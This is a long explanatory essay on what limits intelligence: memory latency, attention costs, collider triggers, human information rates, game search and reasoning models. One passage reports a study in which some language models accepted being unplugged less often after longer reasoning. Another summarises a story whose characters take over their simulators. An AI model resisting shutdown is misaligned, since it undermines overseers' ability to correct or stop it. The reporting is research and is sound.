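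Extra connections do not help when each lookup depends on the result of the previous one, as in a binary search of a sorted list. The delay per lookup then matters more than the bandwidth, and that delay grows with the size of the data store.

Every bit takes up space, so if engineers pack bits as tightly as they can, a store of N bits has a volume proportional to N. The most compact shape is a ball with the processor at its centre, and a ball's radius grows with the cube root of its volume. A request has to travel out to the bit and the answer has to come back, neither faster than light, so the time to reach a typical item grows at least as fast as the cube root of N. The table assumes a memory that holds a terabyte in every cubic centimetre.

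| Size of store | Radius | Light's round trip to the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 6 millimetres | 0.04 nanoseconds |
| 1,000 terabytes | 6 centimetres | 0.4 nanoseconds |
| 1 million terabytes | 62 centimetres | 4 nanoseconds |
| 1 billion terabytes | 6 metres | 41 nanoseconds |

At the same density, a three-dimensional memory that holds a thousand times more data is ten times wider, so light takes ten times longer to reach its farthest item. Flat memory is worse because its width grows with the square root of its capacity, so a thousandfold increase puts the farthest item about 32 times farther away. Today's memory chips are far slower than the limit set by the speed of light, but designers respond to the same problem by keeping a small, fast memory next to the processor for the data it uses most. This works only if the data needed next is predictable.

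### Relating the parts

Once the data has arrived, the time needed to make sense of it depends on how many comparisons the reader has to make between its parts. Checking a list of a million names for duplicates by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons. Sorting the list first puts any duplicates next to each other and takes about 20 million. Text is harder, because a clause on page 300 of a contract may depend on a definition on page 3, and the reader does not know in advance which pairs of passages matter.

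The standard design for language models uses full attention, in which every layer compares each token with itself and all the tokens before it. For n tokens there are n(n+1)/2 pairs, or roughly half of n². A text of 100,000 tokens has about 5 billion pairs and a text of a million has about 500 billion, so ten times the length takes a hundred times the comparisons. The rest of the model's work grows in proportion to the length, so the comparisons are only a small share of the work in short texts.

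Some schemes reduce computation by skipping some of the pairs. Sliding-window attention compares each token with only a fixed number of recent tokens, so older ones can influence it only indirectly, through later layers. Sparse attention compares a small selection of tokens, which can come from any part of the text. Linear attention replaces the comparisons with a running summary, which takes the same amount of work to update however long the text becomes but cannot preserve every detail. Many models mix these methods. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 use three linear layers for every full one, which cuts the squared term to a quarter.

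Companies with closed models seldom describe their designs, but the waiting time gives some indication. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported tests on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, and two from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. The testers sent each model between 50,000 and 900,000 tokens of old books, told it to reply only "OK", and timed the wait for the first token. A new random number near the start of each prompt kept the companies' servers from reusing earlier work on the text. The testers then fitted the waiting time with a curve

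T = α + βx + γx²

where x is the length in millions of tokens. The size of γ shows how strongly the squared term affects the wait. For Sol, γ was about 10.4 seconds, and for Terra about 8. For Sonnet it was close to zero, and a straight line fitted as well as a curve.

| Model | Fitted wait for 850,000 tokens | Extra wait for 10,000 more tokens, at 100,000 | At 1 million | At 10 million (extrapolated) |
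|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.2 s | 0.07 s | 0.22 s | 1.66 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0 s | 0.14 s | 0.32 s | 2.20 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.5 s | 0.13 s | 0.13 s | 0.13 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.1 s | 0.22 s | 0.22 s | 0.22 s |

At the lengths these models accept today, the squared term makes little difference to the total. Terra and Sonnet take about the same time to read 850,000 tokens, which would take a person 44 hours at four words a second. The squared term would make a serious difference for much longer texts. If the fitted curves held at ten million tokens, Sol would take about 19 minutes to start answering and Sonnet just over two minutes. Epoch AI presented those figures as a stress test, since its measurements stop below a million tokens.

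The results suggest that Anthropic's models rely much less on full attention, but timing them from outside cannot prove this. A company could also flatten the curve by giving long prompts more chips, and the data for Opus were too noisy to rule out a squared term. Since the only correct answer was "OK", the test did not measure whether skipping comparisons reduced the models' understanding.

OpenAI has partly avoided long texts. Its programming tool Codex normally condenses a conversation before it reaches 272,000 tokens, above which OpenAI charges double for input. A later model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had a γ 59% lower than GPT-6 Sol's. It read 850,000 tokens in 15.1 seconds, compared with 17.4 for GPT-6 Sol, but its wait at 50,000 tokens was longer, at 2.3 seconds instead of 1.3.

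### The collider that throws away nearly everything

Some data arrives too fast to store, let alone to search for relationships. At the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, bunches of protons cross inside the detectors up to 40 million times per second. *The ATLAS Trigger System* (Toffolin, 2026) gives the size of one fully recorded crossing in ATLAS, one of the two largest detectors, as 1.5 megabytes. Storing every crossing at that peak rate would require saving 60 terabytes per second, and a home connection would need three weeks to download one second of that data.

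Physicists therefore built a trigger, a system that decides which crossings to keep. Its first level consists of custom electronics that use only coarse readings of energy and of muons, which are heavier relatives of electrons. At CMS, the other large detector, this takes about 4 microseconds, during which up to 160 more crossings occur. Buffers hold the full data in the meantime and would overflow if the decision took too long. *Novel Probes of Quark-Gluon Plasma Evolution in Heavy-Ion Collisions* (2025) gives this reason for the time limit at ATLAS, which was about 2.5 microseconds.

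About 100,000 crossings per second, or one in 400, pass this test in ATLAS. Software on roughly 60,000 processor cores then examines each one in full detail, typically for 300 milliseconds, and keeps about 3,000 per second. The software is examining about 30,000 crossings at any moment. Without the first-level test, that number would be 12 million, and ATLAS would need at least that many cores. The detailed examination is practical only because a cruder test, about 100,000 times faster, has already removed more than 99% of the crossings.

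The software applies the same principle to its own steps. The CMS Collaboration's *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger* (2026) reports that quick checks of energy and muons come first, and slower work, such as reconstructing every particle, waits until a crossing has passed them. One of the last steps uses a neural network to recognize sprays of particles that began with a bottom quark. Particles containing a bottom quark travel a few millimetres before they decay, so the software must trace many tracks precisely enough to see that some start slightly away from the collision point. CMS recorded about 7,000 crossings per second for physics in 2024.

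Much of CMS's recent improvement came from better algorithms. For the run that began in 2022, its programmers replaced a track search that made several passes over the data with one that makes a single main pass. The new search finds more of the real tracks, reports fewer false ones, and takes much less time. Because the deadline is fixed, the time saved can go to more careful tests.

Nobody can recover a rejected crossing, so if an unknown particle left traces that the first level does not select for, the collider might have produced it for years without anyone noticing. Physicists reduce this risk by recording more crossings in less detail. *Strategy and performance of the CMS long-lived particle trigger program* (2026) describes "data scouting", in which CMS stores only a summary of what its software found. ATLAS stores similar summaries of 4.5 kilobytes, about 330 times smaller than a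 full record. It also saves some crossings to process during shutdowns, when computers are available.

These figures describe a run that ended on 27 June 2026. The beams are expected to return in 2030 with around 200 proton collisions per crossing, according to the ATLAS Collaboration's *ATLAS enters the high-luminosity era* (2026). CMS averaged 57 in 2024, so each decision will require separating several times as many collisions.

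### A billion bits in, ten bits out

People also discard almost all the information their senses gather. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that human senses gather about a billion bits per second while human behaviour uses about ten. They defined the second figure as the number of bits needed to specify what a person did, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task, such as how hard a typist strikes the keys. An expert typist produces 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives ten bits per second.

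People take in information at roughly 10 bits per second even when finger speed doesn't limit them. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without seeing it. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and one record-holder needed 5.5 seconds to take in which of them he had, a rate of 12 bits per second. A champion who memorized a shuffled deck of cards in under 13 seconds reached 18. Ten is only a rough centre, though, since the paper's table gives 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech.

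The most common objection is that the measure leaves out the body. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer that counting the unconscious signals for standing and walking would give a vastly higher rate, although he found the argument for conscious tasks convincing. Paradromics, a brain-implant company with an interest in the answer, calculated that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, checked ten times a second. That overestimates the rate of choices, because joints move together and posture rarely changes completely in a tenth of a second. Even at 465 bits per second, the senses would take in about two million times as much.

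Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts the ten bits but interprets them as the rate of high-level choices. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides a few times per second which face to turn, while trained movements, the spinal cord and the feel of the cube handle the rest. Similarly, a short sentence can convey a lot because speaker and listener already share a language and a situation. On this reading, the number is small because the person and the surroundings supply so much in advance.

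The larger number is more doubtful. Zheng and Meister got it by multiplying the roughly 270 bits per second that one light-sensitive cell can transmit by the six million colour-sensing cells in an eye. This gives the cells' total capacity, which overstates the information they send because neighbouring cells mostly send nearly the same signal. The optic nerve carries at most about 100 million bits per second, and a compressed high-definition film needs only about five million. Measured against the film, people keep one bit in half a million, which is still a far more drastic selection than the collider's.

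Engineers have not yet matched this in machines. In the 2025 essay *Ultra Instinct*, Jang, a researcher at the robot maker 1X, pointed out that no existing software could compress a billion bits per second of sensor data into tokens in real time. A robot that reacts at human speed would need such software or a good way to ignore most of its sensor data.

### How much a few bits can teach

Discarding data would matter less if a clever enough mind could learn almost everything from very little. Yudkowsky defended that idea in *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second, and stop after about six weeks and four million bits. A second batch arrives ten years later. Nearly all the world's best minds work on the bits and conclude that they are successive pictures of a universe with five dimensions. They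 work out much of its physics from the first three pictures. The senders are slow and rather dim beings who are running our universe as a simulation, and humanity takes over their world in three days of the senders' time.

Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might not have considered it the most likely explanation. He also noted that such feats are limited because each additional bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Twenty bits could therefore pick out one theory from a million equally likely ones, and a single photograph contains millions of bits.

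Most observations fall far short of that limit. The number of examples needed to reach a conclusion with a given reliability is called the sample complexity. Suppose a coin lands heads either 50% or 51% of the time. After n flips, the share of heads typically misses the true value by about 0.5/√n, which is a quarter of a percentage point for 40,000 flips. The midpoint, 50.5%, is two typical errors from either value, so a person who uses it as the dividing line will be wrong about 2% of the time. Telling 50% from 60% with the same reliability takes only 400 flips, since a difference ten times larger needs a hundredth as much data.

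Each flip is a full bit of data, but at first it gives less than a ten-thousandth of a bit of information about which coin is being flipped, and thinking harder can't change that. At one flip a minute, even the fastest mind has to wait four weeks for enough flips to tell, unless it finds a better way to examine the coin.

In 2023 the pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, applied similar reasoning to the apple. An observer could learn a great deal from the first few frames, perhaps that objects exist in three dimensions and that this one accelerates, but later frames would mostly repeat the earlier ones. Nothing in them would show that masses attract each other, since the apple might appear to fall because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Two apples falling side by side do not visibly approach one another, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times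 harder than a neighbouring apple pulls on it. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, he needed heavy lead balls, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from telescopes. titotal illustrated the essay with computer-generated pictures of an apple and some grass, made by programs that contained neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity.

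The physicist has the stronger argument about knowledge, because a correct theory on a long list is of little use to a mind that cannot tell which one it is. Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that he said only that general relativity would be under consideration, and that the theory takes less than a kilobyte to write down. But an explanation of the video would also have to cover the camera, the light, the apple and an unseen planet, and simpler explanations would fit the same frames. Yudkowsky's more modest point still holds, because people leave much of the information in their data unused, as the late discovery of CRISPR gene editing suggests.

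*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, distinguishes two limits that are often confused in this debate: what the data contain, and the work it takes to extract it. If someone has three siblings and mentions that the first is male and the second female, no intelligence can deduce the sex of the third. A long encrypted message, by contrast, may fit only one sensible text, yet codebreakers can still be unable to find it. The essay's main example of the second limit is the shortest route through a couple of hundred cities, which it treats as hopeless to find exactly. Trying every route is hopeless, but better methods have solved far larger cases, so the second limit, unlike the first, depends on cleverness.

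The essay concluded that intelligence consists largely of learned patterns that a system can reuse. Learning them takes a great deal of data and time, but afterwards a few bits of new information can be enough, because they only have to select among things the system already knows. A language model trained on physics textbooks can write down general relativity without observing a falling object, because astronomers spent centuries recording the positions of the planets.

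## How much skill extra computation buys

After a system has learned useful patterns, it can still do more or less computing on each problem when someone uses it. This is called test-time computation. Board games are a good way to measure what the extra computation adds, because a researcher can keep a program fixed, give it more time per move and count how many more games it wins.

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the usual measure, the Elo rating, for chess players. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player can expect to score

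1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of the points, with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 100 points means a score of 64%, a lead of 200 means 76%, and a lead of 400 means 91%.

### Training against search in the game of Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones (2021) used Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* because a larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules. He trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method that DeepMind published in 2017. The network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who will win. A tree search then explores the promising moves and the sequences of replies that could follow, which often corrects the network's estimates. The program plays against itself, and the network trains on the results of the searches, so the next search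 starts from better estimates.

The networks ranged from a single unit to eight layers of 1,024 units, and the boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved 2,800 copies at different stages of training and ran about 700 million games between them. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 points. Doubling the computation therefore added about 150 points, enough to win roughly two of every three games. Each one-step increase in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven.

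Jones compared this with a game in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two-thirds of the time. Skill at Hex might then amount to having more strategies to pick from, though Jones allowed that the match could be a coincidence. If Hex worked exactly like the number game, ten times the computation would add 400 points, less than the 500 he measured.

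He then let trained 9×9 networks search between 1 and 512 positions per move. Ten times more training replaced about fifteen times more search. For example, a network trained ten times as long as another of the same size needed to search only about 4 positions per move to match the other searching 64. Search could replace training only up to a point, because each network's strength eventually levelled off as its search grew.

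Jones had expected that improving play through search would take much less computation than improving it through training, because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. But training happens once, and search is repeated at every move. A program that will play only one game should therefore use a lot of computation for search, while one that will play millions should use more for training.

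Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that builders can use such patterns to work out the best network size for a budget before spending it. However, Hex, Connect Four and Pentago are all small games. Jones's program reached perfect play on the largest Hex board tested after about three hours on one graphics card, while chess programs are still far from perfect play.

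### Chess from Turing to AlphaZero

Around 1950, Alan Turing wrote a chess algorithm that looked two moves ahead, and carried it out by hand, taking 15 to 30 minutes per move. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) quotes an estimate that a computer in 2017 could do the same work in under five milliseconds. Running the algorithm about 200,000 times faster would produce the same weak moves sooner. To play better, a program has to use the extra time to look further ahead.

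Steady improvement in chess, Go and weather forecasting has taken exponentially growing computation. In a game where each player always has ten moves to choose from, a machine ten times faster can search only one turn further ahead. Thompson and colleagues collected the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that each tenfold increase in computing went with a gain of 242 rating points, or about 73 per doubling. In Go, they found a gain of 246 points per tenfold increase. In weather forecasting, ten times more computing improved three-day forecasts by a third of a degree.

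The 242 points do not measure speed alone, because programmers also improved their algorithms over those 62 years. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 experiment, tried to separate the two effects in chess by playing Stockfish 8 against slowed-down versions of itself. It estimated that Stockfish would have reached world champion Garry Kasparov's level on a 1994 home computer. IBM's Deep Blue, a much older program, beat Kasparov in 1997 using 480 special-purpose chips that examined 200 million positions per second. The better algorithm had the same effect as 100 to 1,000 times more computing. The estimate ignores memory, since the slowed-down versions kept a modern amount of it. On still slower machines the advantage shrank, because no algorithm can do much in very few steps.

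AlphaZero searched far fewer positions still. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a 100-game match against Stockfish at one minute per move. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, yet won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Its network had learned to direct the search towards the few lines that mattered. One of Stockfish's developers objected to the match conditions, including the fixed minute per move and the one gigabyte of memory Stockfish had for storing search results.

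Counting positions also understates AlphaZero's computation, because its network did a great deal of arithmetic on each one. The four Google chips it ran on could do up to about 370 trillion small operations per second, or more than 4 billion per position. The match therefore shows that AlphaZero got more out of each position, but not that it needed fewer operations.

### What another doubling is worth

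The cleanest way to test how speed affects skill is to run one program with different amounts of search. The computer scientist Ken Thompson did this in the late 1970s with his chess machine Belle. Each additional turn of lookahead raised Belle's rating by about 250 points at first, but by less once the rating passed 2,000.

Meloni (2021), in *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, repeated the experiment with Stockfish 13 in more than 110,000 games, with limits ranging from 1 position per move to 256 million. Stockfish needed fewer than 100,000 positions per move to beat an older engine rated about as high as Deep Blue. Deep Blue had examined 100,000 positions every half a millisecond. Each doubling improved Stockfish's play less than the one before, and the last doublings added almost nothing.

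In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style network with 6.3 million weights in two and a half days on eight graphics cards, which cost $43.20 to rent. He then tested it against Stockfish 13, using Meloni's curve to set Stockfish's ratings.

| Positions per move | Rating of Braun's network | Rating of Stockfish 13 |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | |
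| 1,000 | 2,925 | 1,700 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 2,470 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 3,100 |

The network gained about 140 points per doubling between 100 and 1,000 positions, 57 in the next range and 41 in the last. Stockfish gained about 230 per doubling between 1,000 and 10,000 positions and 190 between 10,000 and 100,000. It started much lower and was still improving rapidly where the network had begun to level off. Thinking times within each row differ, because Stockfish searches 100,000 positions in a fraction of a second, while Braun's network needs a few seconds.

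The network's gains may have levelled off partly because of how Braun ran it. To keep the graphics card busy, he had the program explore 4 lines at once when searching 10,000 positions and 16 when searching 100,000, so it chose each line without knowing the results of the others. But the gains of Stockfish and another engine, Houdini 3, also shrank. In a 2013 test, doubling Houdini's search from 2,000 to 4,000 positions added 303 points, while doubling it from 2 million to 4 million added 79.

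The gains from extra computation shrink in chess partly because of draws. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so two nearly perfect programs will draw most of their games even if one is much faster. Silver and colleagues noted that this compresses the rating scale at the top. The shrinking gains therefore reflect a ceiling on results as well as a limit on what search can find, and extra speed might keep helping for longer on a problem with a more distant ceiling.

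### Can a weak network catch up by searching more?

Braun also trained a small network, with 13.4 times fewer weights, on 20 million positions from the large network's training. The small network reached a rating of 2,873 when searching 100,000 positions per move, while the large one reached 2,925 when searching 1,000. The small network was 52 points behind despite searching a hundred times as many positions, which took about seven times as much arithmetic.

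At shallow depths the tradeoff between search and network size was more even. Another small network matched its larger teacher when it searched 850 positions to the teacher's 64, which took the same amount of arithmetic. But in the time the teacher needed for 64 positions, the small network could search only 186, partly because managing the search tree takes time however small the network is. With 186 positions, it lost by 166 points.

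Braun found signs that players with better judgement gain more from deeper search. A third small network trailed its teacher by 176 points when each searched 25 positions, and by 258 when each searched 250. If that pattern is general, speed and cleverness are partly complements, because extra speed helps the cleverer player more.

Today's strongest engines combine the two. Stockfish used to judge positions with formulas written and tuned by people. Since 2020 it has used a small neural network designed so that each move changes only a few of its inputs, which lets an ordinary processor update the result quickly. Meloni found that at high position counts, the version with the network matched the old version while examining one-sixteenth as many positions. It took about twice as long on each position, which reduced its advantage at equal time to about 50 to 60 points. According to the Chessprogramming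 wiki, the developers removed the old formulas in Stockfish 16, released in June 2023.

Leela Chess Zero, an open project modelled on AlphaZero, uses a much larger network and a much slower search than Stockfish. In Meloni's tests its rating was above 2,200 without looking ahead and about 3,000, higher than any human's, when it searched 100 positions. It gained more from extra search than Stockfish did up to about 10,000 positions, but its gains then levelled off, leaving Stockfish ahead at long thinking times. Wikipedia's *Stockfish (chess)* gives Stockfish an estimated rating of 3,653 in June 2026 and lists it as the winner of every main event of the leading computer championship since 2020. The most successful design in chess has been a very fast search guided by a modest amount of learned judgement.

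### Language models that think for longer

Reasoning models are language models that can spend more computation on a question by writing more before they answer. OpenAI released the first widely used ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. On this index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

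The faster rise reflects more than longer thinking, because companies also trained the newer models differently and with more computing. Some pairs of models in Epoch AI's data allow a fairer comparison. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from its V3 model and released the two less than a month apart. R1 scores 139.7 and V3 scores 133.1. Alibaba released two versions of one Qwen3 model in July 2025, and the reasoning version scores 144.8 against 139.0 for the other. Learning to reason at length therefore added about six points in both cases, or a year of progress at the older rate.

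Once a model has learned to reason, extra computation adds less to its skill. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more computation for each answer.

| Model | Standard version | Pro version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

The largest gain equals less than three months of progress at the recent rate, and every gain is within the index's margin of error. The later models seem to gain more, which would fit Braun's finding about better networks, but five uncertain differences are weak evidence for a trend.

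Extra computation can help more on individual tests. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, an early version of o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. That is about five percentage points for each tenfold increase in computation, a gradual gain like those in chess and weather forecasting.

The best amount of reasoning can also be very small. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) tested models that answer questions about sound recordings. Before special training, accuracy fell sharply as reasoning got longer. After ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, accuracy rose and fell with no clear benefit from longer reasoning. When training also rewarded good reasoning and penalized needless length, accuracy peaked at 77.1% with 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, or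 about 30 words.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning does harm

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which more reasoning makes large models worse. They tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in two ways. In one, they asked for a particular amount of reasoning. In the other, they let the model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question, and compared the answers that used less reasoning with those that used more.

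The simplest task was to count two items, such as an apple and an orange, in a question that also contained irrelevant probabilities or lines of computer code. The correct answer was always two. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the irrelevant material was mathematical, and to about 80% when it was code. When DeepSeek R1 set the length of its own reasoning and the question contained five distractions, its accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. In their written reasoning, models tried to use every detail in the question and returned to the distractions after reaching the simple answer.

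OpenAI's o3 was mostly unaffected by the distractions, but it made mistakes on questions that resembled famous puzzles. One version described a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday and asked how many rooms there were. o3 often applied the elaborate solution to the birthday puzzle instead of answering "one". Adding more irrelevant material raised its score, apparently because that made the puzzle harder to recognize.

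In a more realistic task, the models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were by far the best predictor. When it reasoned longer, Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predicted little. Showing the models a few example students with their real grades largely corrected this.

On logic puzzles that require keeping track of many clues, all nine models did worse on their longer answers when they chose the length themselves. In the longest answers, they tried one arrangement after another and reconsidered deductions that were already correct. But mistakes may also cause some of the extra length, since a model that has made one often writes more before it finishes. When researchers set the length instead, the results were mixed, and several models improved with more reasoning.

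Extra reasoning also changed answers that express a preference. On questions such as how the model felt about being unplugged, Claude Sonnet 4 gave accepting answers 60% of the time without long reasoning and 47% with it. For o3, the share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to find failures, and on standard arithmetic tests the same models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. All nine models are several generations old. The failures still show how thinking longer differs from searching deeper in chess. A chess program follows the rules of the game at every step, so each line it explores gives it accurate information about the position. A language model builds each paragraph on the previous one, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows unless the model can run a test or check the facts.

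### Finding a clever program by trying them all

With unlimited speed, a machine would not need to start with a good method, because it could find one by trying every possible program. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described an efficient way to do this for problems whose answers are easy to check. Finding two smaller factors of 8,051 takes some searching, for example, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

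Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains Levin's search in its simplest form. The computer runs all programs at once, but gives the first program every second step, the second program every fourth step, the third every eighth, and so on. It checks every answer that any program produces and stops at the first correct one. In Levin's own version, a program's share of the time depends on its length in bits, and each extra bit halves it. If a program of L bits would solve the problem in T steps, checking included, the whole search takes at most

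2^L × T

steps. Nobody has to know beforehand which program works.

For a program of 100 bits, about as long as a dozen letters of text, the factor is about 10^30. At the 10^21 operations per second that Reilly and Lloyd estimated for all the world's computers, the search would take about 40 years even if the program itself took only one step. Useful programs are usually much longer. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, used an estimate that the whole universe has performed at most 10^120 operations so far. Even using all of them, Levin's search would be guaranteed to find only solutions of up to about 400 bits, the length of a 50-letter sentence.

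Özkural concluded that a learner has to build on what it already knows. Finding a 1,000-bit program in one go takes about 2^1000, or 10^301, trials. If the program consists of twenty 50-bit pieces, and the machine can recognize each piece before the whole program works, the search needs only about 2 × 10^16 trials. A leading AI chip could make that many in under a minute if each took one step. Training by self-play is similar, because each round starts from the judgement gained in the last.

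Hutter's algorithm covers a wider class of problems, including many whose answers are hard to check. It needs an exact description of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it. One part of the algorithm spends 10% of the time listing every possible mathematical proof in order. It looks for proofs that some other program always gives the same answers as the slow one within a stated time. Another 10% goes on calculating those time limits for the case at hand. The remaining 80% goes on running whichever program currently has the lowest limit. If some program has a proven time limit of t, the algorithm takes at most

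5t + d × (time to calculate t) + c

steps, where c and d depend on that program but not on the size of the case.

For large enough cases, the algorithm is therefore at most about five times slower than any proven method whose time limit is quick to calculate, including methods that nobody has discovered. Given only the school method for multiplying matrices, it would eventually find and use a method as good as the one in OpenAI's recent proof. But c is more than 2 raised to the length of the proof in bits. Even a proof of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, would make c larger than 10^300 steps. Hutter called the constants "tremendous" and suggested that replacing the blind listing of proofs with a good theorem prover could shrink them. AI systems that propose proofs for a computer to check do something like this, using learned judgement to choose which proofs to try, much as AlphaZero does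 to choose which moves to explore.

These results identify the problems that enough speed alone would solve. The problems include playing chess perfectly, finding a faster program for an exactly specified task, and inverting a function that is easy to compute, for example to break a code whose messages are recognizable when decoded.

Speed is not enough when even the fastest possible method is too slow, since both searches only approach the speed of the best program. It is also not enough when the answer depends on observations nobody has made. Hutter added that his theorem does not help with poorly specified problems, and many of the things people most want from intelligence are of this kind. Nobody can write an exact test for a good novel, a wise policy or a promising line of research, so a search through all programs would have no criterion for stopping.

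## Faster machines or better algorithms: where progress has come from

Progress on real problems has come from both faster computers and better algorithms. People, and lately AI systems, found those algorithms without trying all possible programs. Because computers and algorithms improved at the same time, dividing the credit between them requires holding one fixed, in an experiment or in a calculation.

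### Old programs on new computers

The most quoted estimate concerns linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when the goal and all the limits are simple sums, such as how much of each product a factory should make with a fixed number of workers and machines. The mathematician Martin Grötschel found that one production planning model would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003, which is 43 million times faster. He credited a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and 43,000 to better algorithms. Because these factors multiply, they are easier to compare as doublings, about 10 from hardware and 15 from algorithms. The figures became well known through a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, and brianpeiris's *Algorithms Rule Performance* reproduces the passage for programmers. They describe only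 one model, and the 82 years is an estimate, not a measured time.

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran this experiment on actual computers with another kind of problem. SAT is the 3-SAT puzzle of true-or-false choices without the limit of three variables per condition. They ran three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer, and three dating from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer with a 467-megahertz processor. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 puzzles.

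The table gives the average number of puzzles solved by the three solvers in each group.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old machine did slightly better than old solvers on the new one, so Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. The bottom right corner of the table shows the effect of combining them. New hardware alone added 27 puzzles and new algorithms alone added 41, but together they added 138, about twice the sum. About half of the gain came from having both, so it can't be credited to either one alone.

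Both groups of solvers used clause learning, which became the dominant method in the late 1990s. When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver works out which choices caused it and adds a condition that forbids that combination. The newer solvers added refinements such as simplifying the puzzle before and during the search, deleting learned conditions that no longer help, and using better ways to choose which variable to try next.

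The contest has two weaknesses that bias the result towards algorithms. The researchers used only solvers that run on one processor core, which leaves most of a 2019 computer's processing power unused. They also took their puzzles from a collection that programmers had often used to tune modern solvers, which may have made those solvers look better than they are.

### A survey of algorithm families

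Linear programming and SAT are famous partly because researchers have made so much progress on them, so they are not typical. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) tried to avoid this bias by taking 113 problems from computer science textbooks and tracing the family of algorithms for each one back to the 1940s. Around half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in new ways. For problems of moderate size, 30% to 43% of the families had improved at least as much as hardware had.

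The result depends on the size of the problem because the survey compared formulas for the number of steps. Replacing a method that takes n² steps with one that takes n log n (logarithms in this section are to base 2) cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 100 for a thousand items, 50,000 for a million and 33 million for a billion. Thompson told MIT News in *How quickly do algorithms improve* that for billions or trillions of data points, better algorithms matter substantially more than better hardware. The formulas ignore constant factors and the time a computer spends moving data, so they indicate only roughly how fast a program runs.

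### The Fourier transform

The Fourier transform is a good example of both the size of these gains and their limits. It splits a signal, such as a recording of a chord, into the frequencies that make it up. Calculating each frequency separately takes about n² steps for a signal of n points. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, splits the points into even-numbered and odd-numbered halves, transforms each half, and combines the results in about n steps. It transforms each half in the same way, halving again until only single points remain. A billion points can be halved about 30 times, so the total is about 30 billion steps, compared with about a billion billion for the separate calculations.

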